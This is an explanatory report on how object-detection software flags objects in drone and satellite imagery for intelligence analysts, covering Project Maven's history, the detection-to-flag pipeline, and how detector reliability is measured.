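# How object-detection systems tip and cue intelligence analysts in real-time surveillance

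## What does it mean for a machine to tip or cue an analyst?

Military and intelligence agencies film and photograph far more than their staff can look at, so they run object-detection software over the imagery. The software learns from labelled examples to mark and name objects in a picture, such as trucks, people and ships. An analyst, who examines the imagery and reports what it shows, checks the marks.

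In a typical case, an analyst some hours into her shift is watching live video from a drone circling over a town. She is looking at a doorway in the middle of the picture. A box labeled "vehicle" appears around a pickup truck at the edge of the frame, and she looks at the truck.

When a detection system draws a box around a truck on an analyst's screen, the box is usually both a tip and a cue. It is a tip because it alerts her that something of possible interest has appeared, and a cue because it shows her where to look. This report uses "flag" for any machine-made tip or cue that an analyst sees. The box doesn't show whether the truck matters, so the analyst still has to work out whether the driver is delivering bread or explosives.

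### From cueing sensors to cueing people

Before object-detection software, tipping and cueing already described one sensor directing another, which is useful because different sensors are good at different things. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Commander’s Handbook for Persistent Surveillance* (2011) quotes three military authors who explain that intercepted signals can locate a target but may not show who it is, while full-motion video (continuous video from a drone or aircraft, live or replayed) can follow a target without identifying it. The handbook therefore called for smoother "tipping, cueing, and communications procedures among collection assets". The UK government's *JDN 1/23*, a doctrine note on surveillance and reconnaissance, lists "cross-cueing" as one way to keep sensors responsive.

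CorpWatch's *Drone, Inc*, an investigation of the drone industry, gives an example of one machine cueing another. A person on a target list briefly turns on a listed mobile phone. A drone or a ground tower picks up the signal, and a network message points the nearest drone camera at the phone. The analyst watching the video might not know why the camera moved.

Satellite engineers use the two words more strictly. In a 2025 project at the European Space Agency's Φ-lab, the wide-view "Tip" satellite detects anomalies and the "Cue" satellite takes a sharper image of the spot. *An Automated Tip-and-Cue Framework for Optimized Satellite Tasking and Visual Intelligence* (Weissman, Ivry and Cohen, 2025) defines a tip as an alert and a cue as the imaging task that answers it. Its main example is tracking ships, which broadcast their positions by radio. Software forecasts each ship's position from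 its recent track. If the forecast is wrong by more than a set amount, the system issues a tip with a place, a time and a priority score that combines the size of the deviation with how urgently an image is needed. The cue then specifies where and when to take a picture and with what kind of sensor. A scheduler picks the most valuable cues that the available satellites can carry out. Object detectors analyze the new images, the results can trigger further tips, and a person need only read the final report.

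In the newer sense, software directs a person. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the US government. Its undated web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* uses both senses in the phrase "tip-off and alerts to systems, collectors and analysts". Work at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory also covers both. It started from the observation that operators had to look at data from unattended sensors and start any follow-up by hand. Automated cueing would either recommend the next step to the operator or take it automatically.

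Sending a cue to an analyst instead of a camera changes the effect of an error. A wrong cue makes a camera record an empty field, but it makes an analyst stop looking at something else, and the analyst may also come to believe the system's label on the detection box.

### The analyst's job, and why it broke down

Armed forces call the work "processing, exploitation and dissemination". For an analyst on a video feed, it meant watching the screen and identifying, logging and reporting what was there. An essay from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, describes large numbers of analysts doing this at centres mostly in the United States and passing their findings to units overseas. Logging mattered because in 2008 anyone who wanted to find an earlier event had to fast-forward through the recording or search the notes attached to it.

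Drones recorded more video than this arrangement could handle. The same essay repeats an estimate that drones sent back more than 327,000 hours of video in 2011, or 37 years' worth. For 2017, it estimates about 700,000 hours for US Central Command alone, the headquarters responsible for the Middle East. These second-hand estimates measure different things, so they can't be used to calculate a growth rate. At 2,000 working hours a year, it would take 350 people working full time to watch Central Command's 2017 video once.

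That number excludes the work of identifying, logging and reporting, as well as any second look at the footage. Without that work, it seems almost manageable for a military as large as the American one. In some places, nobody was watching the video at all. When Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, visited Baghdad in 2016 and saw video from small tactical drones, he asked who was analysing it and was told that no one was.

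People also miss more rare signals the longer they watch, an effect psychologists have studied since the radar watches of the Second World War. A drone feed with long stretches where nothing happens comes close to the conditions that produce it. Watching for hours leaves analysts less time for other work. Menthe, Goldfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Technology Innovation and the Future of Air Force Intelligence Analysis*, a study for the RAND Corporation, found that routine tasks often kept US Air Force analysts from larger strategic questions. They added that artificial intelligence would not solve this without analysts who had the right skills and training.

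Still imagery has the same problem. In *Testimony of Lt. Gen Michele H. Bredenkamp*, NGA director Bredenkamp (2026) told a House subcommittee in April that the volume of data her agency receives will more than triple by fiscal year 2032. She was defending a budget request. She gave no starting figure in her open statement, so outsiders can't convert the increase into hours or images.

### Earlier attempts at automation

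People have wanted machines to do this work for about as long as there have been satellites. Pierson, a former director for analysis at the NGA, writes in *Sensing the Threat* that the National Photographic Interpretation Center, where American analysts studied reconnaissance film, explored early computational methods during the Cold War. Automatic target recognition, software that looked for particular features of a target in an image, followed in the 1980s and 1990s. It brought small gains, but a change in weather, lighting or terrain could disrupt it. Pierson thinks the experience strengthened a belief among analysts that only people could interpret a complicated scene.

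In March 2008 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, invited bids for a program called VIRAT, the Video and Image Retrieval and Analysis Tool. It was to combine a searchable archive of drone video with live alerts, for instance that a person had just entered a building. VIRAT aimed to detect activities, such as digging, loitering or vehicles forming a convoy, and largely assumed that detecting objects was a solved problem. That assumption looks optimistic now, since the founders of Project Maven started with object detection nine years later.

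In *Motion Imagery Processing and Exploitation (MIPE)*, another RAND study, Cordova, Millard and colleagues (2013) reviewed the tools in between. They recommended software that would draw analysts' attention to the significant frames of a video, and advised buyers to focus on specific kinds of target and setting. One method they considered nearly ready for use was background subtraction, which removes the still parts of a scene so that moving objects stand out. They also called for standard tests on footage with known contents, which suggests that buyers had no common way to compare tools.

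The next change was deep learning, in which a program learns the distinguishing features of objects from large numbers of labelled pictures. In October 2016 the Pentagon's intelligence office set up a working group to find an automated solution to the video problem. According to the Modern War Institute, the group studied the options for two months and concluded that it should look to Silicon Valley rather than the usual defence laboratories and contractors. Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, saw a demonstration that put dots on vehicles and asked for a formal proposal.

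In April 2017 Work created the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, better known as Project Maven. Its first task was to automate the analysis of drone video in the campaign against ISIS, using "computer vision algorithms for object detection, classification, and alerts". The first software reached users by the end of that year. Pierson argues that Maven survived, where four decades of predecessors had struggled, because its scope was narrow. The team took one useful function and fitted it into work that analysts were already doing.

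### Who runs Maven now, and who uses it

Maven has since grown well beyond drone video. The NGA took over its imagery work in January 2023. Most users now know the name from the Maven Smart System, Palantir's map and workflow software that shows Maven's detections alongside other data. In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make the system a program of record (an established acquisition program) by the end of September. He also ordered it to move Maven from the NGA to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office.

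That office became the Super Intelligence Office after an executive order in September told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". It is unclear who directs Maven inside the office. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported on November 24 that Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm the program director's name. An anonymous source told her that Colonel Molly Solsbury no longer held the post.

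The number of users has risen fast. In 2025 the system had about 20,000 active users, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*. A senior Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) put the figure at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran had begun. In October the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026).

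These counts come from officials and give little indication of how many people work with flags. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the system now also serves logistics, readiness and budgeting, and budget officers don't need object detections. Many account holders also log in infrequently. In 2024 Central Command had roughly 13,000 Maven accounts, and about 2,500 of the holders logged in at least a few times a week.

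It is also unclear how much flags have changed the ordinary analyst's work. Bredenkamp testified that her analysts use detections from programs like Maven to sort through imagery quickly. Pierson wrote that, as of January 2026, US agencies still relied mainly on people scanning images by hand. Both accounts can be true of a large organisation, and each supported a cause, since Bredenkamp was seeking money and Pierson wanted faster adoption. The Department of War OIG conducted an official evaluation, the *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven*, but classified the final report, including its one recommendation.

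### The words for what can go wrong

Some terms from engineering and psychology are needed before going further, and the analyst with the pickup truck can illustrate most of them.

The program that drew the box is a detector, a trained model that marks where objects are in an image and names their class. It gives each detection a confidence score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for stronger matches. Someone must also choose a threshold, the score above which a detection appears on the screen as a flag. Lowering the threshold flags more of the real trucks, but also more shadows and market stalls that look like trucks.

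If a detector labels a market stall "vehicle", the flag is a false alarm because no vehicle is there. If it gives a harmless bread truck the same label, the flag is correct. A detector can therefore be consistently correct without finding anything that matters. A miss is the opposite error, and either the machine or the analyst can make it. The machine misses a truck when it doesn't flag it, and the analyst misses one when she doesn't report it. She may catch a truck that the machine missed, and she may also pass over one that it flagged.

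The proportion of flags that are correct depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common the objects of interest are in the material. Suppose 1,000 vehicles pass under the drone and one is a rocket launcher. A detector that finds the launcher but mistakes one in a hundred of the other vehicles for a launcher will produce about ten false alarms and one correct flag. This is the normal situation because most military searches are for rare things.

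Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its reliability warrants, and it leads to two kinds of error. An analyst makes an error of omission if she misses a man with a rifle because no box appeared around him, and an error of commission if she reports a launcher because the system labeled a water tanker as one. Algorithm aversion is relying on the output less than its reliability warrants, as when she dismisses a flag she should have followed up because she saw false alarms all morning.

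### Three jobs for a flag

How much harm each of these errors does depends on what the flag is for. The box around the pickup was an alert during live watching, when the analyst's attention in the next few seconds is scarce. A false alarm pulls her eyes off the doorway, perhaps just as someone comes out. After a miss, the recording survives, but it may be too late to warn a patrol. Special operations troops who tried Maven early on wanted alerts about activity in areas next to the one on the analyst's screen, where no person would be watching to catch what the machine missed.

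Sorting a backlog is less urgent. The detector scans thousands of stored images, and the analyst opens the flagged ones first. She can dismiss a false alarm at a glance, so it makes sense to set the threshold low and accept many false alarms. Misses are the greater worry because nothing alerts her to them. Unflagged images go to the end of the queue, and if the backlog grows faster than people can clear it, nobody may ever open them. The images are still stored, though, so a better detector can search them later.

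Flags can also nominate an item for further action, in which case a mistake can affect people other than the analyst. If the action is more collection, a false alarm uses up a satellite pass or hours of drone time that someone else had requested. Under British doctrine, managers set a priority line below which requests go unmet, because there will be too few sensors for all of them. A false nomination above the line can push a sound request below it. The damage is limited, though, and the new picture will often reveal the mistake.

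If the action is targeting, the mistake may lead to a strike, which later imagery cannot undo. Pierson points out that analysis often requires knowing only that an object is a tank or a truck, whereas targeting may require distinguishing a T-72 tank from a T-90, with legal consequences and a risk of escalation if the answer is wrong. A detection good enough to sort a backlog may therefore be inadequate for nominating a target.

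Software makes it easy to move from one use to the other. Maven's early users discussed being able to click on a dot that the detector had placed on an object to give it a target identification. The pace that commanders want leaves little time to notice the difference. MeriTalk reported that Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then the NGA's director, described an Army goal for a single unit to make a thousand decisions an hour, each choosing or dismissing a target. If a targeting cell of twenty people, the size one Army corps has used with Maven, divided those decisions evenly, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

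## How does a video feed become a flag on the analyst's screen?

A chain of programs produces the box around the pickup truck, and the analyst sees very little of that chain. The Pentagon has published few details of Maven's software, but *Contextual Sense Making by Fusing Scene Classification, Detections, and Events* (Bosch, Nassar and colleagues, 2020) describes a comparable system for drone video, built at the consulting firm Accenture. Academic papers on object detection explain most of the rest.

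### From video to boxes

Video is a series of still pictures, commonly 30 a second, and a detector usually processes each one separately. Satellite images are so large that software cuts them into tiles before running the detector. A tile's edge can split a ship in two, and neither half may look much like a ship, so engineers usually let the tiles overlap.

Examining every frame takes a lot of computing power, which is scarce on a drone. Bosch and colleagues therefore run a scene classifier before the detector. It labels each frame as high, medium or low altitude, as water, or as "uneventful", and the system can skip the remaining steps for uneventful frames. If the classifier mislabels a frame of a man lying in a field as uneventful, the detector never runs on it, and the analyst has no way of knowing that the system missed him.

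Skipping frames on a fixed schedule lowers accuracy. *Albireo* (Taherin, Cano and colleagues, 2026) found that skipping every second frame of dashcam video lowered a standard accuracy score by 8.6 percentage points, and skipping four frames in five lowered it by 28.8. Running the detector only when the software's estimates of where the objects were became uncertain worked better. This cut energy use by 12% to 18% and kept accuracy within 1.2 points of the full version.

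For each frame it examines, the detector produces a list of boxes, each with a position, a class such as "vehicle", and a confidence score. Most detectors can only use class names they learned in training, which can lead to odd labels. In Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026), the journalist Katrina Manson recalled that Maven's first models had originally learned to recognise things like wedding cakes and bridal veils, and that in military use they labelled a cloud as a school bus. An analyst can spot that mistake at once, but is much less likely to notice a truck that the detector failed to box.

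### Three kinds of detector

A two-stage detector first proposes regions of the picture that might contain something, then examines each region to identify the object and adjust the box around it. This method is accurate but slow, because the work grows with the number of proposals. A one-stage detector predicts boxes and classes across the whole picture in a single pass. As *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains, many of these detectors start from preset tall, wide and square shapes called anchor boxes and predict how far the real object differs from them.

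YOLO is the best-known family of one-stage detectors. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report in *Ultralytics YOLO26* that their newest version takes between 1.7 and 11.8 milliseconds per image on a modest graphics processor, depending on model size. At 30 frames per second, a new frame arrives every 33 milliseconds, so even the largest model can keep up with a live feed.

Most objects seen from a drone are small, which makes them harder to detect. A one-stage detector works on a coarse grid laid over the picture. In earlier YOLO versions, a training object smaller than the spacing between grid points could fall between them, and the detector then learned nothing from it. Jocher and colleagues changed the training so that the detector learns from every small object.

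Detectors also tend to draw several boxes around the same truck. Most one-stage and two-stage systems remove the extras with a procedure called non-maximum suppression. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes any box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the next highest. When two trucks are parked close together, the procedure can delete the box of a real truck. An analyst who looks closely will see the second truck, but an automatic count will miss it. *Real-Time Oriented Object Detection Transformer in Remote Sensing Images* (2026) adds that the procedure takes time and can give unstable results in crowded overhead scenes.

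Transformer detectors avoid this step. They have a fixed number of slots, each of which outputs one object or nothing. During training, the software pairs each real object with exactly one slot, so the model learns not to report it twice. *UFO-DETR* (2026), which proposes such a detector, reports that the approach offers a better balance of speed and accuracy for small objects in drone images. Jocher and colleagues, who make the rival YOLO, object that transformers often need large pretrained components and operations that some hardware handles badly. But their new model borrows the one-to-one pairing, so the two families are now less distinct.

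### Objects named in words

A detector with a fixed list of object types has to be retrained on newly collected, labelled examples before it can find a new type. An open-vocabulary detector can search for a written name, such as "overturned truck", because it has learned from many captioned pictures to match words with parts of an image. The open-vocabulary version of YOLO26 also accepts a sample picture, or can suggest names without a prompt.

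Open-vocabulary detectors, which search for objects named in text, would suit intelligence work well, since analysts often look for things nobody has labelled. So far, general-purpose models do badly on aerial and satellite images. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (Tsourveloudis, 2026) tested five of them on 3,592 such images containing 86,558 objects of 80 kinds. The best model found a quarter of the objects, and 69% of its boxes were wrong. Another, Grounding DINO, found only 218 objects when given all 80 names at once, but about 3,400 when given one name at a time and only names of objects that were in the image.

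A real user wouldn't know in advance what was in the picture, but could shorten the list of object names, for example by dropping ships when the drone is over a desert. Rewording the names helped less. When Tsourveloudis added "aerial view of" to each name, 93% of Grounding DINO's boxes were correct, but it found just 2% of the objects. None of the five models had been trained on aerial images, so the results are weak evidence of how a model would perform after an agency had adapted it to its own imagery.

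Searching by words also creates a new kind of error. If an analyst types "vessel" and gets nothing, they can't tell from the empty screen whether there are no ships or the model responds better to "ship".

Vision-language models can also write a description of the scene. Bosch and colleagues tried an early version because a box gives only an object's type and location. "Two men loading crates into a white pickup" is far more useful than "vehicle", but it is harder to check, because the men, the crates and the loading could each be wrong and the model may not give each a separate score. Tsourveloudis notes that large multimodal models are often worse than specialised detectors at locating small objects from the air. For now, it probably makes sense to use a detector to find the truck and a vision-language model to describe it.

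### Following the truck

A minute of video showing one truck contains 1,800 frames, and so up to 1,800 separate detections. Tracking software joins them into one object. Bosch and colleagues assigned boxes in two consecutive frames to the same track if they had the same class and overlapped enough. More elaborate trackers estimate the truck's speed, predict where it will be in the next frame, and look for a detection near that spot.

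Bosch and colleagues admit that their method performed worse in crowds, with fast objects, and when something blocked the view. *Detector-Integrated Multi-Cue Association for Occlusion-Aware UAV Multi-Object Tracking* (2026) describes the usual result, in which a vehicle passes behind trees or under a bridge and reappears with a new identity. The log then lists two trucks instead of one. If two trucks swap identities, the error is worse, because a stranger's truck gets the history of a suspect's. An analyst watching live might catch the swap, but someone reading the log the next day probably won't.

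The drone's own movement makes it harder to detect objects and to link them from frame to frame. *Breaking Smooth-Motion Assumptions* (2026) collected 42 drone videos with abrupt camera movement, blur and sudden changes of scale, and found that leading trackers struggled with both tasks.

Trackers also have to deal with flicker. A detector may find a truck in nearly every frame but lose it in a few, because a tiny change in the picture moves its score from 0.52 to 0.48 when the threshold is 0.5. In *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors*, Hosoya, Suganuma and Okatani (2019) found that, after excluding obvious causes such as blur and blocked views, most of the remaining misses occurred where an object's shape fell between two anchor boxes. The problem is common. *Why Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2022) measured detectors' frame-to-frame consistency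 at between 83.2% and 97.1% on different sets of video.

A tracker can hide the flicker by continuing to draw the box where it predicts the truck will be. In Taherin and colleagues' tests, this improved accuracy more than any other part of their system. But some boxes on the screen then mark predictions rather than detections. If the truck stops behind a wall, its box may keep moving for a moment. The analyst can't tell a predicted box from a detected one unless the display draws them differently.

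### Placing the truck on a map

To find the truck's coordinates, software follows an imaginary line from the camera through the box to the ground. It needs the drone's position, the camera's angle, the height of the terrain and the exact time of the frame. *Validating Terrain Models in Digital Twins for Trustworthy sUAS Operations* (2025) lists several causes of errors in the angle reading, including worn parts, drifting calibration and delayed signals.

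A small error in the camera's angle causes a larger error on the map when the object is farther away. If the truck is two kilometres from a camera that points 30 degrees below the horizon, an error of one degree in the tilt moves the dot on the map by about 70 metres. *Distant Object Localisation from Noisy Image Segmentation Sequences* (2025) tested a location method on drone video of a telecom mast about 700 metres away and a smoke cloud about 1.8 kilometres away. In one test, the researchers expected errors of 50 to 200 metres.

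Such an error isn't visible in the video, because the box is still on the truck. The analyst may notice it on the map if the dot is in a river, but not if it is on the house next door.

Accounts differ on whether Maven could initially put detected objects on a map. Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) reported that the team had paired its detector with Minotaur, a Navy and Marine Corps program that did this. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw Maven, said analysts had previously done it by hand. But the Modern War Institute's *Big Data at War*, co-written by the head of US Special Operations Command, says that adding locations was not possible in the startup phase. The accounts may describe different units.

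### Deciding what to show

The software now has a list of tracked objects with locations. Most are of no interest, so people set rules in advance for which ones become flags. The simplest rule is a minimum confidence score, which can differ between scenes. In scenes without water, Bosch and colleagues accepted a boat only if it scored at least 0.9. That removes many obvious mistakes, but it could also hide a real boat on a trailer, and the analyst would never know that the detector had found it.

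Other rules detect events. In the same system, two people whose boxes touched or nearly touched could count as a meeting. If a new person's box overlapped a vehicle's, the software logged someone getting out. The tracker's mistakes can therefore produce false events. If a man passes briefly behind a parked car and the tracker gives him a new identity when he reappears, this rule would log him as getting out of the car. The analyst can correct the error by replaying the clip, if she has time.

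Many systems also require persistence, meaning the detector must find the object in several frames before a flag appears. Radar engineers use the same kind of rule. In *Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cognitive Radar Resource Management* (2026), the radar starts tracking a target after three detections in four scans.

Suppose a detector finds a real object in 60% of frames and draws a false box in 5% of them, and the rule requires three detections in five frames. If each frame is independent of the others, like a fresh toss of a coin, the chance of passing the rule is

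10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

where p is the chance of a detection in one frame. The three terms are the chances of exactly three, four and five detections. For the real object, they add up to 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078, or about 68%. For the false box, they come to about 0.12%.

An hour of video has 108,000 frames, so the raw detector would draw 5,400 false boxes. Checking the same video in runs of five frames would produce about 25 false flags. A looser rule would find more real objects but raise many more false alarms. Requiring only one detection in five frames, for example, would find 99% of the objects but raise a false flag in 23% of the runs. *An Efficient Method for Evaluating the Feasibility of Spaceborne SAR* (2025) makes the same point about finding ships with satellite radar.

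But real frames are not independent, because the truck, the light and the drone hardly change in the sixth of a second that five frames cover. Motro and Ghosh (2019) argue in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* that a detector that errs on one frame will probably err again on a nearly identical one.

Suppose, for example, that in 2% of the runs a bush shaped like a crouching man gets a false box in every frame, and that random errors account for the rest of the 5%. The rule removes nearly all the random errors but lets every bush through. False flags now appear in about 2% of the runs, roughly seventeen times the rate given by the simple calculation.

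Misses also change when frames aren't independent. If the detector never finds the 30% of trucks that are under trees but finds the others in 86% of frames, the average is still 60%, and the rule still catches about 68% of the trucks. A second run of five frames would raise the share caught to 90% if the frames were independent, but with the trees that share can't rise above 70%, however long the drone watches from the same angle.

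In a self-driving example from Motro and Ghosh, a tracker has been tracking a car reliably, then misses it for three time steps in a row. If misses are independent and happen 5% of the time, three in a row are so unlikely that the chance the car is still there is only 11%. If misses tend to come in streaks, the chance is about 88%. A tracker designed for independent misses can therefore drop a car that is still there when misses come in streaks.

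Persistence rules can still help a great deal. In *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026), confirming detections over time cut false alarms from 52% of harmless clips to 4%, while the system still detected 23 of 24 real events. The test used only 49 clips and covered fire and smoke, not trucks.

Longer runs contain more varied frames, but they delay the flag. *Robust Computer-Vision based Construction Site Detection for Assistive-Technology Applications* (2025) settled on a vote over 50 frames, which takes about 1.7 seconds at 30 frames a second, and found little benefit from using more frames. A man who crosses an alley in one second might not appear in enough frames to trigger a flag.

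If flags still arrive faster than the analyst can check them, the software has to rank them. Sorting by confidence score is easy, but it favours large objects in plain view over a rocket launcher half hidden by a net. Giving dangerous classes priority fixes that, but it also brings more objects mistaken for launchers to the top. Either way, if the analyst's shift ends after fifty flags, the object ranked fifty-first goes unseen, just as if the software had failed to detect it.

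### Somalia: a display that analysts switched off

Even if all of these steps work tolerably, the system can still fail at the display, as it did in Maven's first deployment. Most of the public detail comes from Manson, who interviewed hundreds of people for her 2026 book on the project. Kraus (2026), reviewing the book in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, wonders whether some of them gave her a curated view. Their account of this deployment is easier to believe because they were mostly describing their own failure.

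In an interview with Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson explained that the team chose Somalia partly because a failure there would upset few people and partly because one member knew a local commander. The team had to fit the software into older military systems with many security checks, and it fit poorly.

The display showed the detector's result for each frame as it came, so a box appeared when the detector found a man and vanished a fraction of a second later when it lost him. Flashing draws the eye, so the flicker probably drew the most attention to the objects the detector was least sure of. The software also marked everything it recognised, including objects nobody cared about. The analysts found the software distracting and soon stopped using it.

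More than half of the detections were wrong, which must have made things worse. But even a perfect detector with the same display would have put a box around every parked car.

Maven then sent someone who understood how analysts work with drone video. This person worked alongside them, effectively as free labour, and encouraged them to try the software again and adjust it. One question was whether to mark a person with a box or a blob. A solid blob is easy to see but, unlike a box, it can cover the weapon on a man's shoulder, which may be the most important thing in the picture.

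The breakthrough came during a live raid, when the software marked someone hiding in the bushes whom no one watching had seen. Even the person sent to promote Maven had thought it would never work. The story would be stronger evidence if we knew how often the software had marked people who weren't there. Manson told Hendrix that Maven remained "extremely shonky for years after that".

Early users generally saw the boxes in whatever program they already used to watch drone video. Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran Maven, wanted a map instead, with a white dot that a user could click to get a target's coordinates. That idea grew into the Maven Smart System, which now combines about 179 data feeds (Bateman and Manson, 2026, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*).

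A map makes it much easier to see how objects relate to each other, but a dot gives less information than a picture. An analyst watching the video can see that a vehicle labelled "launcher" is a water tanker. A wrong label, a swapped identity and a 70-metre location error all look like an ordinary dot on the map until she opens the image behind it.

### Accepting, rejecting and retraining

The analyst then accepts or rejects the flag, which can happen very quickly. One officer, describing to Manson how he agreed with the software's conclusions, said, "Accept. Accept. Accept." His account doesn't show whether the detections were right.

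Her decision can also become training data. In the 2017 trial that Government Executive described, analysts corrected the software's mistakes and the team updated it six times in about eight days. The software needed the updates because its training video came from somewhere else, and the new area had more scrub, fewer buildings and animals that had not appeared in some of that footage.

Elsewhere, video came back from the field much more slowly. The Modern War Institute essay describes engineers mailing hard drives to units in the field, which filled them with video and sent them to Florida. Staff there copied, sorted and labelled the material before it went to a laboratory. Fifty or more drives were in transit at any time. Pierson writes that secrecy rules still often keep developers from the data they need, and that approval procedures freeze a model at the approved version.

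The analyst's decisions also give developers incomplete feedback. When she rejects a flag, they get an example of a false alarm, but they get nothing about objects that both she and the system missed. If she spots an object the system missed, she has to stop and draw a box around it, which is hard to do during a raid. And if she accepts a water tanker as a launcher, the next version may learn to label water tankers as launchers. She won't see the effect of that mistake until the new version arrives, and she may never connect the two.

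### Cueing a second sensor

A flag can also trigger a closer look with another sensor. This helps with the persistence problem, because a different sensor is less likely to repeat a mistake than the next frame of the same video. For example, a bush that looks like a man on an ordinary camera may look quite different in infrared.

Pierson gives an example from Vantor, a satellite imagery company. A container ship became a vessel of interest after signs of possibly suspicious activity, and an automated tipping and cueing engine then monitored it. She doesn't say how long each step took or how often the engine lost the ship.

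As in the ship-tracking scheme of Weissman and colleagues, a scheduler assigns the second satellite. Each handover takes time because the first satellite has to wait for a ground link before it can send its image, and the second has to wait for its commands and then for its orbit to bring it over the ship.

On a live drone feed, the detector adds a delay of a few thousandths of a second, and a persistence rule adds perhaps a second or two. With satellites, the delay can add up to hours. A ship doing 15 knots covers about 56 kilometres in two hours, so the second satellite has to aim at a forecast position. If the forecast is wrong by just two knots, the ship will be more than seven kilometres from the expected spot, outside a 13-kilometre-wide image centred on that spot. An empty image may therefore mean only that the cue was late. If the image shows a similar ship nearby, the software may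 mistake it for the original. An analyst can catch that error if the image is sharp enough to compare the hulls.

Pierson wants to cut the delay by running detectors on the satellites. A satellite could then pass on a ship's position without sending the whole image to the ground, which would use less of its limited radio capacity. But the satellite might never send down images in which the detector finds nothing, so analysts might have no chance to find a ship the detector missed.

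## How is a detector's reliability measured, and what do the measures hide?

Officials and companies often describe a detector with one accuracy figure, such as 60% or 90%. For most software that sorts things into categories, accuracy is the share of decisions that are correct. That share has no clear meaning in object detection. As *A Robust Deep Learning Framework for Prominence Detection through Composite Feature Representations* (2026) explains, nobody labels regions with nothing to find, so there is no way to count how often the detector correctly ignored them.

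Dividing the image into squares would make those decisions countable, but the resulting accuracy figure would be useless. If an area of 10,000 square kilometres containing 200 vehicles were divided into a million squares, each 100 metres wide, software that never marked anything would be right about at least 99.98% of the squares.

"90% accurate" might mean that 90% of a detector's flags are correct, that it flags 90% of the real objects, or that it correctly names 90% of the objects it finds. The same detector can score very differently on these measures. *Algorithm and Software group collaboration project* (Bedient, 2022) describes an aircraft detector from a project with Sandia National Laboratories. In one test, it was right 96% of the time when it labelled something a fighter jet but found only 39% of the fighter jets, and either figure could be quoted as its accuracy.

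The NGA says Maven has improved its models to "meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance", but it gives no figures. To interpret the claim, a reader would need to know which people the models were compared with, how long those people had to look, and how many false alarms they and the models each raised.

### When a box counts as correct

Testers compare the detector's boxes with boxes that people have drawn around the real objects. The usual measure of fit is intersection over union, or IoU:

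IoU = area where the two boxes overlap ÷ total area that the two boxes cover

Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that don't overlap have an IoU of 0. Testers commonly accept a box if its IoU is at least 0.5 and its class is right. Each real object can match only one box, so *Zephyron* (2026), a design for a solar-assisted survey robot, counts a second box on the same object as a false alarm.

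Judging detections by IoU works badly for tiny objects. In *Correctness Metric Matters*, Zhang and Su (2026) studied people in infrared drone images, the smallest of whom filled a box of about 4 by 12 pixels. If the detector's box is two pixels too far to the right and one too low, the overlap is 2 × 11 = 22 pixels and the two boxes together cover 74. The IoU is 0.30, so the detection fails. The same shift on a box of 32 by 96 pixels gives an IoU of about 0.87, which passes easily.

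Zhang and Su used a distance-based measure, which doesn't become stricter as objects shrink, to recheck the boxes that had failed the 0.5 test. Of the boxes where no other person could have confused the match, 84% passed. An analyst would have looked at the right person in most of these cases, yet the standard test counts each one as a false alarm and, because the real person is left without a matching box, also as a miss.

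IoU also measures the fit only within the picture, so it doesn't capture errors in the truck's position on the map.

### Precision, recall and the curve between them

Once testers have matched the boxes, they can calculate the two most useful figures:

precision = correct flags ÷ all flags

recall = real objects flagged ÷ all real objects

Some papers combine precision and recall in an F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) and is low if either figure is low. When Tsourveloudis tested open-vocabulary detectors on aerial images, the most cautious models had precision of 36% to 93% but found only 0.3% to 3.9% of the objects. No model tested had an F1 above 28%. But F1 gives false alarms and misses equal weight, which rarely suits the job. Tsourveloudis suggests that even the model whose boxes were mostly wrong might be the better choice after a disaster, because people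 can filter out false alarms but can't recover a survivor the software missed.

Precision and recall both depend on the threshold. Lowering it can only raise recall, and usually reduces precision. If testers try every threshold and plot the results, they get a precision-recall curve. Average precision, or AP, is the area under that curve, and mean average precision, or mAP, is the mean of the AP values for all N classes:

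AP = ∫ p(r) dr, from r = 0 to r = 1

mAP = (AP₁ + AP₂ + … + AP_N) ÷ N

Here p(r) is the precision at recall r. Suppose a test contains four trucks and the detector draws six boxes. Ranked from highest score to lowest, the boxes are right, wrong, right, right, wrong and wrong. Precision is 1 at the first truck, 2/3 at the second and 3/4 at the third. The detector misses the fourth, which counts as 0. The average of the four numbers is about 0.60.

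*Designing Object Detection Models for TinyML* (2025) describes two common benchmark conventions. The older PASCAL VOC benchmark samples the precision-recall curve at 11 levels of recall, while COCO repeats the calculation at ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95 and averages the results. A detector that draws loose boxes can therefore score well on PASCAL VOC and poorly on COCO. *ROD-Dataset* (2026) argues that the COCO figure is a poor guide for a system that only has to alert someone, because a loose box is enough for that purpose, while a missing one is a failure.

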